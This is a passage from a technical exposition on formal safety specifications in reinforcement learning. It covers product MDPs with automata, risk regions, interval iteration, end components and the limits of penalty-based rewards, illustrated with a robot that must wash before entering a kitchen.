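Remembering the automaton state is enough because the product is an MDP, and reaching a violated pair depends on the past only through the current pair. Baier and colleagues cite the standard result that some memoryless, deterministic policy achieves the highest probability of reaching a given set of states, and a similar result for the lowest. No policy with a longer memory can therefore have a lower risk than the best memoryless policy on the product. The robot has three actions in each of (hall, q0), (hall, q1) and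 (dirty room, q1), so there are 3³ = 27 memoryless, deterministic policies to compare. Without the automaton there are only nine, because the robot must choose the same action in both hall pairs.

Random choices can still help when the robot has to trade risk against speed. Suppose it should reach the kitchen as quickly as possible with a risk of at most 0.01. If it takes "short" first and then "rush" whenever it lands in the dirty room, it needs 1.18 steps on average, but the risk is 0.02. If it instead goes back from the dirty room and takes "long", it needs 1.3 steps on average and has no risk. The second option is the best deterministic choice on the product, since the first exceeds the limit. If the robot tosses a fair coin in (dirty room, q1) to choose between "rush" and "back", and takes "long" after going back, the risk is exactly 0.01 and the average is 1.24 steps. This policy is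 randomised, but its choices still depend only on the current pair.

### What goes wrong when the automaton guesses

Baier and colleagues note that there is no straightforward way to define the product's transition probabilities when the automaton is nondeterministic. Giving each successor the full probability P(s′ | s, a) would make the total exceed 1. Dividing the probability among them would add randomness that the environment does not have. The remaining option is to let the policy choose the successor, but it must do so before it is known which choice will turn out well.

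An automaton for the robot's rule could guess, after the first label, whether the next label will contain d. A run stops without accepting if the guess is wrong and otherwise continues as in the original automaton. One of the two guesses is right for every trace, so the new automaton accepts the same traces as the original.

In the product, however, the policy must guess, before the robot moves, whether it will enter the dirty room. The policy "short, then back, then long" has a true risk of 0. If it guesses that the robot will avoid the room, it is wrong with probability 0.1, so its computed risk is 0.1. If it guesses that the robot will enter, its computed risk is 0.9. A search for policies with no risk would therefore discard "short" altogether.

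The error is more dangerous if the guessing automaton accepts bad prefixes instead. Suppose the robot takes "short" and then "rush", with a true risk of 0.02. If the policy guesses that the robot will avoid the dirty room, the automaton stops in every run where the robot does land there, so it accepts none of the violations and the computed risk is 0. Minimising the computed risk therefore favours policies that guess wrong.

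Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) state in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* that the best probability of acceptance in the product never exceeds the best true probability, but may fall short of it. In their example, an automaton accepts every sequence of the letters a and b but must predict each letter before reading it. If the letters come from fair coin tosses, the true probability of acceptance is 1, but the probability in the product is 0.

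For a safety rule, the subset construction can always remove the guessing, though the automaton may become much larger.

### Automata whose guesses do no harm

Goals over infinite runs are harder to handle with deterministic automata. One such goal is ◇□¬d, which requires that from some point on the robot never enters the dirty room again. Katoen gives a requirement of this form as an example that no deterministic Büchi automaton can express. Deterministic Rabin automata can express it, but Hahn and colleagues point out that the Rabin acceptance condition does not translate naturally into rewards for a learner.

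A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton keeps the simpler acceptance condition and confines nondeterministic choices to its first part. For ◇□¬d, the automaton stays in the first part and at some moment jumps to a second part, where it remains in an accepting state until it reads d. After that, it can no longer accept. Hasanbeig and colleagues represent each possible jump by an extra action in the product, which changes the automaton state with probability 1 and leaves the environment state unchanged.

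The robot can jump at any time. If it jumps in the hall and then takes "short", it fails with probability 0.1. If it waits until it is in the kitchen, it cannot fail, and it reaches the kitchen with probability 1 under every policy. The best value in the product is therefore 1, which is also the true value.

This works because the robot can postpone the guess until chance no longer affects the answer. Not every limit-deterministic automaton allows that. Hahn and colleagues, in *Omega-Regular Objectives*, compare two automata for "always a, or always b". One can wait as long as both facts hold, and the other must choose between a and b on the first label. Suppose both facts hold in the first state, and a fair coin then decides whether only a or only b holds forever. Every run satisfies the requirement. The automaton that waits gives a value of 1 and the one that chooses immediately gives ½.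 (This requirement happens to be a safety property, so a deterministic automaton would avoid the problem.)

An automaton is *good for MDPs* if the best value in the product equals the true value for every finite MDP. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) explains the idea as a game against nature, in which the automaton's choices must not prevent the player from maximising the probability of acceptance. Hahn and colleagues list three classes that were already known to qualify:

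- deterministic automata;
- good-for-games automata, whose choices can always rely on the past alone, even against an opponent;
- limit-deterministic automata that meet some side conditions.

"Slim" automata never have more than two successors for a label. Having fewer choices helps a learner more than a verification program, because the program can work backwards from the accepting components to find the right jump, whereas a learner has to try the jumps and may be unable to undo a wrong one. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (2025) uses the good-for-MDP property to shrink the automaton before forming the product.

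The guarantee depends on knowing the probabilities. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers models in which each probability is known only to lie in an interval, and nature picks the actual distribution after the controller has acted. Automata that are good for MDPs then give the correct value only for a restricted class, called stable models. The general case needs good-for-games automata, because nature acts as an opponent that can exploit a bad guess.

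### Size and several rules at once

The product has at most |S| × |Q| pairs, and each environment transition appears at most once for each automaton state. Baier and colleagues show that the extreme reachability probabilities can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, which here is the product. The product can still be large, because |Q| may be very large compared with the formula it came from. For example, the traffic rule's automaton has 103 states, so its product with an environment of 10,000 states could have up to 1.03 million pairs.

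A forward search from the initial pair avoids storing pairs that cannot occur, such as the robot's seven missing pairs. If only the risk matters, one can also merge all violated pairs into a single state that the run never leaves.

When there are several rules, their automata run in parallel and each one reads every label. RWTH Aachen's lecture notes *Verifying Regular Safety Properties* define the combined automaton on pairs of states, where a pair accepts if both components accept. This is correct when acceptance means that a rule still holds. If acceptance means that a rule has been broken, the combined automaton should accept when either component does, because requiring both would flag a run only after the system had broken both rules.

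Suppose the robot must also visit the dirty room at most once. That rule needs three automaton states, for no visit, one visit and a violation. The two rules have 3 × 3 = 9 combined states, and the product with the environment has 45 pairs, of which 16 are reachable. Each further rule multiplies the number of combined states, so ten rules with three states each give 59,049, before multiplying by the number of environment states.

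For a fixed policy, one can often avoid this growth by checking each rule in its own product and adding up the probabilities of breaking each rule. The sum is an upper bound on the probability of breaking at least one rule, but the bound is loose if the same runs tend to break several. Finding the best policy for all the rules together generally requires the combined product, because the right action may depend on the state of every automaton.

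### From verification to learning without a stored product

These constructions come from program verification. Katoen credits Moshe Vardi's 1985 work with proving that the relevant sets of runs have well-defined probabilities and that deciding whether a Markov chain satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete. According to Hahn and colleagues, Vardi also noticed that a limited form of nondeterminism is harmless in such problems. In 1988, Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced suitable limit-deterministic automata for MDPs. Hahn and colleagues describe this as the last fundamental change to the automata used for MDPs before their own.

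Reinforcement learning usually has to work without the transition probabilities that verification programs normally take as input. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues brought the product into reinforcement learning, using a deterministic Rabin automaton and estimating the probabilities while the agent acted. They tested the method on a grid world and a traffic network. Hahn and colleagues later found counterexamples to the 2014 paper's claim about the rewards, but kept the product.

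A learner does not have to store the product as a table of pairs. Its program can keep a single variable for the current automaton state:

1. At the start of an episode, read the label of s₀ and set q to δ(q0, L(s₀)).
2. Choose an action from the pair (s, q).
3. Observe the new state s′, set q to δ(q, L(s′)), and return to step 2.

Tracking the automaton state as the agent moves requires the automaton and the labels but no transition probabilities, and each step takes one look-up in the automaton's table. Hasanbeig and colleagues define their product for a known MDP, then drop that assumption because both parts of their automaton are deterministic and the program can compute the next automaton state during the run. The agent still chooses jumps as actions.

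Sadigh and colleagues use the structure of the product to learn faster. Pairs with the same environment state have the same transition probabilities for the environment part, so one observation can update the estimates for all of them. The robot reaches (hall, q1) only after visiting the dirty room, but each time it takes "short" from (hall, q0), it also improves the estimate for (hall, q1).

They also deal with systems that cannot restart after a violation. A traffic network keeps running, but its automaton would stay in a rejecting state and the learner would gain nothing more, so their program resets the automaton from time to time. The reset also erases history. If it happens while the robot is in (hall, q1), the product continues from (hall, q0), and an unwashed robot can enter the kitchen without a recorded violation. When measuring risk, it is safer to reset the automaton only when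 the environment resets.

In their version for image-based tasks such as the submarine game, Goodall and Belardinelli do not give the policy the automaton state at all. Instead, its input comes from a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step and learns to predict violations. The network must learn the memory that δ would have provided exactly, so the safety guarantees hold only as far as the network's model of the environment is accurate.

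## Computing where a violation can no longer be avoided

A robot in the pair (chute, q1) has not yet broken its rule, but its next step leads to (kitchen, q2) under every policy. Goodall and Belardinelli mention two similar cases, a car that can no longer stop before an obstacle and a submarine that fails to surface before its oxygen runs out. A program can find such cases by searching the product before the robot sets off, but it cannot find them from the automaton alone.

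### Four regions and how they nest

The *minimum risk* of a pair is the lowest probability of breaking the rule that any policy can achieve from there, and the *maximum risk* is the highest. Memoryless policies on the product attain both values, so a minimum risk of 0 means that some policy has no risk.

"Irrecoverable" could refer to any of the first three of these regions:

- The *dead pairs* are those whose automaton state is dead, which depends only on the rule.
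- The *unavoidable-violation states* have a minimum risk of 1, so every policy breaks the rule with probability 1.
- The *positive-risk pairs* have a minimum risk above 0, so every policy breaks the rule with some positive probability.
- The *zero-risk region* contains the pairs with a minimum risk of 0.

Every dead pair is an unavoidable-violation state, and every unavoidable-violation state is a positive-risk pair. The zero-risk region contains all the remaining pairs.

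| Pair | Minimum risk | Maximum risk | Smallest region that contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (kitchen, q2) | 1 | 1 | dead |
| (chute, q1) | 1 | 1 | unavoidable violation |
| (hall, q1) | 0 | 1 | zero risk |
| (dirty room, q1) | 0 | 1 | zero risk |
| (hall, q0) | 0 | 0.1 | zero risk |
| (wash station, q0) | 0 | 0 | zero risk |
| (chute, q0) | 0 | 0 | zero risk |
| (kitchen, q0) | 0 | 0 | zero risk |

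Classifying a pair requires both its place and its automaton state. The chute is harmless with q0, but with q1 a violation is unavoidable there. In the hall, a violation can still be avoided with q1.

In this building, the positive-risk pairs and the unavoidable-violation states are the same two pairs. They differ if someone locks the door from the dirty room back to the hall. The robot can then choose only "rush", which breaks the rule with probability 0.2, or "slide", which is certain to break it. The minimum risk of (dirty room, q1) becomes 0.2, so the pair has positive risk but a violation can still be avoided. If the robot rushes without breaking the rule, it reaches the wash station and is back in the zero-risk region. No action in an unavoidable-violation state can lead to a pair with a lower minimum risk, because a policy could otherwise take that action and break the rule with probability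 below 1.

Many applications allow a small risk of violation. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) therefore classify states using a risk threshold ε. The risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the safest policy. A state is "safe" if every action has a risk of at most ε, "critical" if only some do, "dangerous" if none do, and "unsafe" if a violation has already happened.

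With ε = 0.05, the pair (hall, q0) is safe, because even after "short" the robot can go back and wash. The pair (hall, q1) is critical, because the risk is 0 for "long", 0.9 for "short" and 1 for "slide". With the door locked, (dirty room, q1) is dangerous for ε = 0.05 but only critical for ε = 0.25. These categories also depend on a horizon, because Rieder and colleagues count only violations within a fixed number of steps. With a horizon of one step, "slide" in (hall, q1) would have a risk of 0, because the robot doesn't enter the kitchen until the second step.

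### Finding the probabilities 0 and 1 in the graph

To find the pairs with a minimum risk of exactly 0 or 1, a program needs to know only which transitions are possible. Forejt and colleagues give the algorithms. This one finds the zero-risk region:

1. Let R be the set of violated pairs.
2. Add to R every pair in which each available action can lead into R.
3. Repeat step 2 until R stops growing. The pairs outside R form the zero-risk region.

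For the robot, R initially contains only (kitchen, q2). The search adds (chute, q1), whose only action leads to (kitchen, q2), and then stops. It does not add (hall, q1) because "long" cannot lead into R, and it does not add (dirty room, q1) because "back" cannot lead into R. In general, every pair outside R has an action that keeps the run outside R, and a policy that always picks such an action has no risk. With the door locked, the search takes one more round. After adding (chute, q1), it adds (dirty room, q1) because both remaining actions in the dirty room can lead into R.

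The unavoidable-violation states are a subset of R:

1. Let U be the final set R.
2. Remove from U every pair with an action that can lead outside U.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The robot's two positive-risk pairs both remain in U. With the door locked, the program removes (dirty room, q1), because "rush" can lead to the wash station. No run from the remaining pairs can reach the zero-risk region. There are finitely many of these pairs and each has a positive minimum risk, so at every point the chance of a later violation is at least some fixed positive number. Because this bound holds throughout the run, a violation happens with probability 1.

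This second search assumes that violated pairs lead only to violated pairs. That is true for a safety automaton, but if a run could leave the target, the program would first have to remove the target's outgoing transitions.

For the maximum risk, the first search must instead add every pair in which *some* action can lead into R. No policy can break the rule from the remaining pairs, which here are (wash station, q0), (chute, q0) and (kitchen, q0).

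The program finds the pairs with a maximum risk of 1 by a nested search. It starts with a set V of all pairs. It then keeps only the pairs in V that have a path to a violated pair using actions whose every outcome lies in V, and repeats this step until V stops shrinking. The first pass removes the three harmless pairs. The second removes (hall, q0), because its only route to a violation begins with "short", which may lead to (kitchen, q0), a pair already removed. The remaining four pairs have a maximum risk of 1.

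### Equations for the remaining pairs

For pairs whose minimum risk lies strictly between 0 and 1, the program needs the actual probabilities. Let x(s) be the minimum risk of a pair s. The graph searches have already fixed x(s) at 0 or 1 for some pairs, and the others satisfy the Bellman equation

x(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next pairs s′. The risk of a pair is thus the average risk of its successors under the best action. For the maximum risk, "max" replaces "min".

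In the original building, the searches determine every minimum risk and all but one maximum risk. The remaining equation is

x(hall, q0) = max(0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, 0, 0) = 0.1,

with one entry each for "short", "long" and "slide". With the door locked, the minimum risk in the dirty room is

x(dirty room, q1) = min(0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1, 1) = 0.2.

Linear programming can solve these equations exactly. For the minimum risk, the program maximises the sum of all x(s), subject to x(s) ≤ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′) for every undecided pair s and every action a. The constraints keep each value at or below that of its lowest-risk action, and maximising raises it to that limit. In the locked building, the constraints are x ≤ 0.2 and x ≤ 1, so the result is again 0.2.

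Linear programming is exact but does not scale well. Forejt and colleagues compared solution methods on models with 166,016 to 1.87 million states, and left out linear programming because it could not handle these sizes. Value iteration solved the same problems in 0.25 to 638 seconds. It starts with x(s) = 0 for every undecided pair and repeatedly replaces each value with the right-hand side of its equation. The Gauss-Seidel variant uses each new value immediately instead of waiting for the next round, which cut the time for one model from 369 to 190 seconds.

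### Why value iteration can stop too early

The values in value iteration rise towards the true ones but may never reach them, so the program needs a stopping rule. The usual rule is to stop when no value has changed by more than a small tolerance in the last round. But a small change can mean either that the values are almost right or that they are still far off and rising slowly.

Suppose "rush" is the only action in the dirty room and the door often jams. The robot stays in the room with probability 0.998 and reaches the wash station or the kitchen with probability 0.001 each. It is equally likely to reach either first, so the risk is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and the first update gives 0.998 × 0 + 0.001 = 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, the program stops after this update and reports a risk of 0.001. Because the values rise from below, a program that stops early always reports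 too low a risk.

Haddad and Monmege show the same effect in PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (2016). In their example, a run starts midway between two ends and reaches one of them only after ten favourable coin tosses in a row, and any unfavourable toss sends it back to the middle. By symmetry, it reaches a given end first with probability 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.001, PRISM stopped after ten rounds and returned 0.00098. When the stopping rule instead measured the change relative to the value, PRISM returned 0.198 after 780 rounds. In both cases it reported that the iteration had converged.

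Baier, Klein and colleagues, in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, tested a version with 41 states, where the right answer is again 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943 and another model checker, MRMC, returned 0. The paper also reports inaccurate results in standard benchmarks. Such failures seem to be uncommon, since *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that the ordinary method meets the requested accuracy in most case studies. But the method's output doesn't show which results are inaccurate.

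*Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) recounts that no reliable stopping rule was known until two groups independently added upper bounds. Haddad and Monmege call their method interval iteration:

1. Set a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1 for every undecided pair.
2. Update both with the Bellman equation.
3. Stop when the upper and lower values differ by at most the tolerance for every pair.

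The true risk always lies between the two values. In the example with the jammed door, the first round gives 0.001 and 0.999, and after n rounds the gap is 0.998ⁿ. The gap falls below 0.001 after 3,451 rounds, when the interval is about 0.4995 to 0.5005. If the risk only has to be below a given limit, the program can stop as soon as the upper value is below that limit.

Haddad and Monmege also bound the number of rounds by I · ⌈log ε / log(1 − η^I)⌉. Here ε is the tolerance, η is the smallest positive transition probability, and I is a number of steps within which every policy has some chance of reaching a pair with a known value. For the jammed door, I = 1 and η = 0.001, so the bound is 6,905 rounds, about twice the number needed. The bound grows roughly with 1/η^I, so it can become very large for larger I. To account for rounding errors, the program has to round lower values down and upper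 values up, or the interval may miss the true risk.

*Optimistic Value Iteration* describes a faster approach. The program runs ordinary value iteration first, guesses upper values slightly above the result, and then checks them with an update. If the update raises none of the guessed values, they are true upper bounds. For the jammed door, an update turns a guess of 0.002 into 0.002996, so the guess fails. A guess of 0.6 becomes 0.5998, so it is valid. Difficult models may need many attempts, and the method can then take longer than interval iteration.

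### End components

Interval iteration can fail to finish when a policy is able to stay in one place. Suppose the robot in the original building has an extra action, "wait", which leaves it in the hall. The equation for the maximum risk in (hall, q0) is then

x = max(0.1, 0, 0, x),

and every number from 0.1 to 1 solves it. The true value is the smallest solution, 0.1, because waiting forever never breaks the rule. The lower value reaches 0.1 at once, but the upper value stays at 1 and the gap never closes.

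The pair (hall, q0) with the action "wait" is an end component, a set of pairs and actions in which a policy can remain forever and still move from any pair to any other. Forejt and colleagues refer to Luca de Alfaro's thesis for the properties of end components and algorithms that find them.

The condition is stricter than being strongly connected, because none of the chosen actions may lead out of the set. The pairs (hall, q1) and (dirty room, q1) can reach each other, so they form a strongly connected component of the product's graph. They do not form an end component, because "short" leads out of the set to the kitchen with probability 0.9. Without "wait", the robot's product has only two end components, (kitchen, q0) and (kitchen, q2), each with its single action.

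Haddad and Monmege describe a standard way to find the maximal end components, those not contained in a larger one. The program deletes every action that can leave the current set, splits what remains into strongly connected components, and repeats this inside each component until nothing changes. For the pairs (hall, q1) and (dirty room, q1), only "back" remains after the first deletion. No action then leads from the hall to the dirty room, so the set splits into two single pairs with no actions left.

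To compute the maximum risk, interval iteration first takes each maximal end component that a run can leave, merges it into one state, and drops the actions that stay inside it. In the example, this removes "wait", and the upper value falls to 0.1 in one round. Computing the minimum risk does not require this step, because the graph search has already found the end components where a policy can stay without breaking the rule, and the minimum risk there is 0.

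End components are needed for goals that concern the whole infinite run, because whether a run satisfies such a goal depends on the end component in which it finally stays. This follows from two facts that Hahn and colleagues cite. A policy can stay in an end component forever and take each of its actions infinitely often, and under every policy a run reaches some end component with probability 1.

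The rule □(d → ◇w), "after the dirty room, eventually wash", has an automaton with two states, "nothing owed" and "washing owed". The automaton accepts a run that visits "nothing owed" infinitely often. One visit is not enough, since every run from the hall starts in that state. In the product with the original building, the end components are the kitchen with "nothing owed", which is accepting, and the kitchen with "washing owed", which is not. The probability of breaking the rule is the probability of reaching the kitchen with "washing owed", which is at most 0.1 from the start. The program had to find the end components to identify the target pairs. For a safety rule, the target is known from the beginning, because a run that reaches a violated pair has broken the rule, whatever happens afterwards.

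### When the model lacks a transition

Errors in the probabilities do not affect the graph searches as long as the same transitions remain possible. If "short" led to the dirty room with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, all the regions would stay the same. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) shows that end components do not depend on the exact probabilities either. But omitting a possible transition from the model can change a verdict, even if that transition is very unlikely.

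In the model, "long" always leads to the wash station. Suppose that in the real building the robot takes a wrong turn into the kitchen one time in a thousand. Every action in (hall, q1) can now lead to a violation, so the minimum risk there is 0.001. The minimum risk is also 0.001 in (dirty room, q1), where "back" is still the best action. The zero-risk region shrinks from six pairs to four. The policy that takes "short", goes back if necessary and then takes "long" has a risk of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, rather than the 0 computed from the model.

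The error here is small because the robot takes "long" only once. If it repeats an action forever, the minimum risk can change from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot is unwashed in the hall and can only wait. The minimum risk is 0 if waiting never moves it, but 1 if it has a one-in-a-million chance of rolling into the kitchen at each step. In the second case, the probability of a violation in the first 1,000 steps is still only about 0.001.

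Over a fixed number of steps H, the error in the probability of a violation is at most H × η if the modelled distribution for each action differs from the true one by at most η in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event). Goodall and Belardinelli rely on a condition of this kind when their program estimates the model from data. Such estimates easily miss rare transitions, because an outcome absent from the data has an observed frequency of 0. For example, an outcome with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 trials.

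A missing transition can also make a violation look unavoidable when it is not. If the chute drops the robot at the wash station one time in a hundred, the minimum risk of (chute, q1) is 0.99, so the pair is not an unavoidable-violation state. If the chute has a ladder back to the hall that the model omits, the true minimum risk is 0, because the robot can climb out and take "long".

When it is unclear whether an action can have a particular outcome, including that outcome is the cautious choice for the zero-risk region, because an extra outcome can only shrink the region. An extra action can only enlarge it. For the set of unavoidable-violation states, an extra outcome can have either effect. Adding an outcome to "wait" made a violation certain, and adding one to the chute made it avoidable.

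## Training a policy with penalties for entering a rejecting sink

A robot that learns by trial and error usually cannot search for the zero-risk region because it does not know in advance which transitions are possible. Instead, the program that tracks its automaton state can lower its reward when that state is rejecting. Whether the robot then learns the safest policy depends on how this penalty trades off against other rewards and against delay.

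### A reward computed from the automaton

Most reinforcement learning programs maximise the expected discounted return, E[Σ γᵗ · rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of an immediate one. Many learn a Q-value for each state and action, which is the return the robot can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible.

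Omi and colleagues call their safety automaton a "safeguard" and use it to set the reward. When the robot moves to a new pair (s′, q′), it receives

- r_N, the penalty, if q′ lies in a rejecting sink component, and
- r_M, the ordinary task reward from the environment, otherwise.

The penalty replaces the task reward. Because the automaton never leaves the sink, the robot also receives the penalty at every later step. With a penalty of r_N = −1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted return from the step of the violation onward is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10.

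Suppose the task reward in the robot's building is 0 everywhere. In (hall, q1), the Q-value of "long" is 0, so the robot learns to wash. The Q-value of "short" is 0.9 × (−10) = −9, because the robot enters the kitchen with probability 0.9. The Q-value of "slide" is also −9, because sliding makes a violation certain but one step later, and the discount reduces the penalty by a tenth. The action with the highest Q-value is still the correct one here, but the Q-values mix the probability of a violation with its timing.

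*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) describes an earlier method that rewards success instead of penalising failure. The agent receives a positive reward when the automaton reaches an accepting set that it still has to visit, and 0 otherwise. The program ends the episode when the automaton enters a sink, so after a violation the agent loses only the rewards it could have earned later.

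For a pure safety rule, the two methods rank policies identically if the penalty method's task reward is constant. Every safe automaton state is accepting, so the earlier method rewards the robot at every safe step. A reward of 1 for safe steps and 0 afterwards equals a reward of 0 for safe steps and −1 afterwards, plus 1 at every step. The guarantees differ, though. Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that for *some* discount factor close enough to 1, the optimal policy maximises the probability of satisfying the specification. The later theorem on penalties does not need this condition on the discount factor.

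Neither reward keeps the robot safe while it is learning. Hasanbeig and colleagues (2020) handle this separately with a "safe padding", which limits exploration to actions that seem safe given the agent's partial knowledge of its own dynamics and its view of its surroundings. Omi and colleagues tried to reduce violations during training through the order of the lessons, without such a model.

### Strict rules first, permissive rules later

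Progressive safeguarded learning is modeled on parents who relax the rules as a child grows. In a Minecraft grid world, the agent first trains with two simple automata, one forbidding lava and the other forbidding hostile creatures called creepers. The next automaton still forbids both after the agent has picked up wood. A later one permits lava once the agent has taken wood to a workbench, and the last also permits creepers once it has collected wood and iron and visited a smithing table. A person designs this sequence by hand.

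The program keeps a separate set of Q-values for each automaton state. When the agent first reaches a new automaton state q, the program fills in its values from the k nearest ancestors of q in the automaton's graph:

Q((s, q), a) = (1/k) · Σᵢ Γ^(i−1) · Q((s, q₋ᵢ), a), for i = 1, …, k.

Here q₋ᵢ is the i-th ancestor and Γ is a transfer factor between 0 and 1. If an action has the value −10 in each of two ancestors and Γ = 0.5, its value in the new state starts at (−10 − 5)/2 = −7.5. With neural networks, the program instead moves the new state's parameters part of the way towards those of its nearest ancestor.

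This transfer makes the agent cautious if the earlier automaton states are stricter than the later ones, as they are in the Minecraft sequence. An agent that has learned to avoid lava will at first avoid it even where the rule now allows it. In the robot's kitchen rule, however, the later state q1 (dirty) is stricter than its ancestor q0 (clean). The action "short" has the value 0 in (hall, q0). If the robot copies this as its starting value for (hall, q1), where the action is really worth −9, it would have to break the rule to learn the true value.

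### The three experiments

Omi and colleagues compared their method with up to three alternatives:

- ordinary reinforcement learning;
- "intrinsic fear", a method that also penalises states shortly before an unsafe one;
- a "zero-shot" version of their own method, which trains only with the final automaton.

In the Minecraft world, the agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. A chosen move succeeds with probability 0.95, and otherwise the agent moves in a random direction. Over ten runs, the progressive method had far fewer violations than ordinary reinforcement learning and a return close to it. The zero-shot version had a lower return, because it never explored the most rewarding areas, and it also had more violations.

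The second experiment used ViZDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom, where the agent sees only video frames. The agent may touch lava only if it has a shield, and may open the door to an enemy only if it has both a shield and a weapon. Again over ten runs, the progressive method matched the reward of ordinary reinforcement learning and had the fewest violations of the four methods.

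These results are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the size of any improvement. Omi and colleagues plot the violations as curves and give no table of counts. For the Minecraft world, they leave ordinary reinforcement learning and intrinsic fear out of the plot because those methods had "orders of magnitude more violations". They also did not test any method that treats safety as a separate constraint, although their overview of related work lists several.

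In ViZDoom, a larger penalty clearly reduced the number of violations during training, while the final policies earned the same expected reward. So even if any penalty were enough to make the final policy safe, its size would still affect how much damage the agent does during training.

The third experiment fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to decide whether Python code that opens a network connection is safe to deploy. A separate judge, following written instructions, gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and −10 for a wrong one. The first set of instructions accepted any address and port. The second required port 8080, and the third also ruled out addresses that leave the connection open to every network interface. GPT-2 learned when trained on the three sets in order, but it did not achieve a meaningful reward when trained on the third set alone.

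This experiment gives little evidence about safety during training. The only result is the mean reward, and a wrong answer is a misclassification rather than a forbidden sequence of events. Each new instruction also makes the rule stricter, which is the reverse of the Minecraft order, so the benefit may come from starting with an easy task rather than from transferring caution.

### Two cases where the safest policy loses

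In Theorem 15, Omi and colleagues state that, for any penalty r_N below the task reward r_M, a policy that maximises the discounted return also maximises the probability of staying safe. They assume that some safe policy can reach a desired state without a violation, but their proof uses only the weaker assumption that the safest policy has a non-zero chance of staying safe.

The proof gives every safe run the return r_M/(1 − γ) and every violating run the return r_N/(1 − γ). The expected return is then a weighted average of these two constants, which is highest when the probability of safety is highest. But the first constant is correct only if the task reward is the same at every step, and the second is correct only if the run breaks the rule on its first step.

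The error about timing matters when no policy is certain to be safe. In a variant of the building with the locked door, "rush" leads to the kitchen or the wash station with probability 0.5 each, and the chute is so long that a robot that slides reaches the kitchen only at step 10, counting from step 0. The task reward is 0, the penalty is −1 per step and γ = 0.9.

| Action in the dirty room | Probability of violation | Discounted return |
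|---|---|---|
| rush | 0.5 | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |
| slide | 1 | 0.9¹⁰ × (−10) ≈ −3.49 |

The robot learns to slide, although this makes a violation certain. A larger penalty does not change this, because it multiplies both returns by the same factor. "Rush" has the better return once the discount factor γ exceeds 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.933, but if the chute took 100 steps, γ would have to exceed about 0.993.

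Read strictly, the theorem's stated assumption excludes this case, because no policy here is certain to be safe, but it does not exclude the following one. In the original building, with the door unlocked, the robot starts in the dirty room, and a parcel in the chute is worth a one-off reward of 20. If the robot slides, it collects the parcel at step 0 and enters the kitchen unwashed at step 1, so its return is 20 − 0.9 × 10 = 11. If it goes back to the hall and washes, it reaches the kitchen without a violation, but its return is 0. The policy with the highest return is therefore certain to commit a violation, even though a policy with no risk exists and all the task rewards are above the penalty of −1.

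A larger penalty can fix this second case. With a penalty of −p per step, sliding is worth 20 − 9p, so any p above 2.22 makes washing the better choice. But the required size depends on the transition probabilities. If the chute led to the wash station 99 times out of 100 and to the kitchen otherwise, sliding would be worth 20 − 0.09p, and the penalty would have to exceed 222. Because these probabilities are unknown in advance, the designer cannot be certain that a given penalty is large enough.

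If the task reward is a constant c until the violation, the exact return is

c/(1 − γ) − (c − r_N)/(1 − γ) · E[γ^T],

where T is the step on which the robot breaks the rule, and γ^T counts as 0 if it never does. Maximising the return therefore minimises E[γ^T], not the probability of a violation. E[γ^T] does have a useful meaning. It is the probability of a violation before the run ends, if the run has a chance of 1 − γ of ending after each step. With γ = 0.9, a program that minimises it protects a robot that works for about ten steps on average, which is too short a time for many applications.

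The formula also shows when the theorem's conclusion holds. If the task reward is constant and some policy has no risk, the minimum of E[γ^T] is 0, and only policies with no risk achieve it. Any penalty below c is then enough, for any γ above 0. If every policy has some risk, a finite MDP still has a discount factor above which the safest policy has the highest return, but this threshold depends on the unknown probabilities. If the task reward varies, the penalty must also outweigh what the robot can gain by breaking the rule.

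The printed training loss has a similar problem with timing, even though it contains no discount. Omi and colleagues add up the rewards over an episode of fixed length. With a penalty of 1 for each step in the sink, an immediate violation with probability 0.5 gives an average total penalty of 7.5 in a 15-step episode, whereas a certain violation from step 10 gives only 5. Applying the penalty once, on entry to the sink, would avoid this. With no discount and no other rewards, the expected total penalty would then equal the single penalty times the probability of a violation within the episode.

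### No discounted reward works for every environment

No method of designing discounted rewards solves this problem for all transition probabilities. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, say that a translation from rules to rewards preserves optimality if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the rule. The translation may use the states, actions and labels, but it must work for all transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them. They prove that no translation to discounted rewards preserves optimality for the requirement of reaching a goal, and they note that a small change to the proof covers safety. The result holds even if the reward depends on the whole history of the run.

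For safety, the argument can use a robot that must choose between a red door and a blue door.

1. Suppose a violation is certain behind the red door and impossible behind the blue one. Any reward that preserves optimality must give the blue door a higher return, by some margin ε.
2. Now change the probabilities slightly. The red door leads to safety with a tiny probability. Behind the blue door, each step has a tiny probability of causing a violation.
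3. The red door is now the safer choice, because a robot behind the blue door will eventually break the rule with probability 1.
4. The discounted return depends mostly on the first steps, which have hardly changed. If the new probabilities are small enough, the two returns move by less than ε in total, and the blue door still has the higher return.

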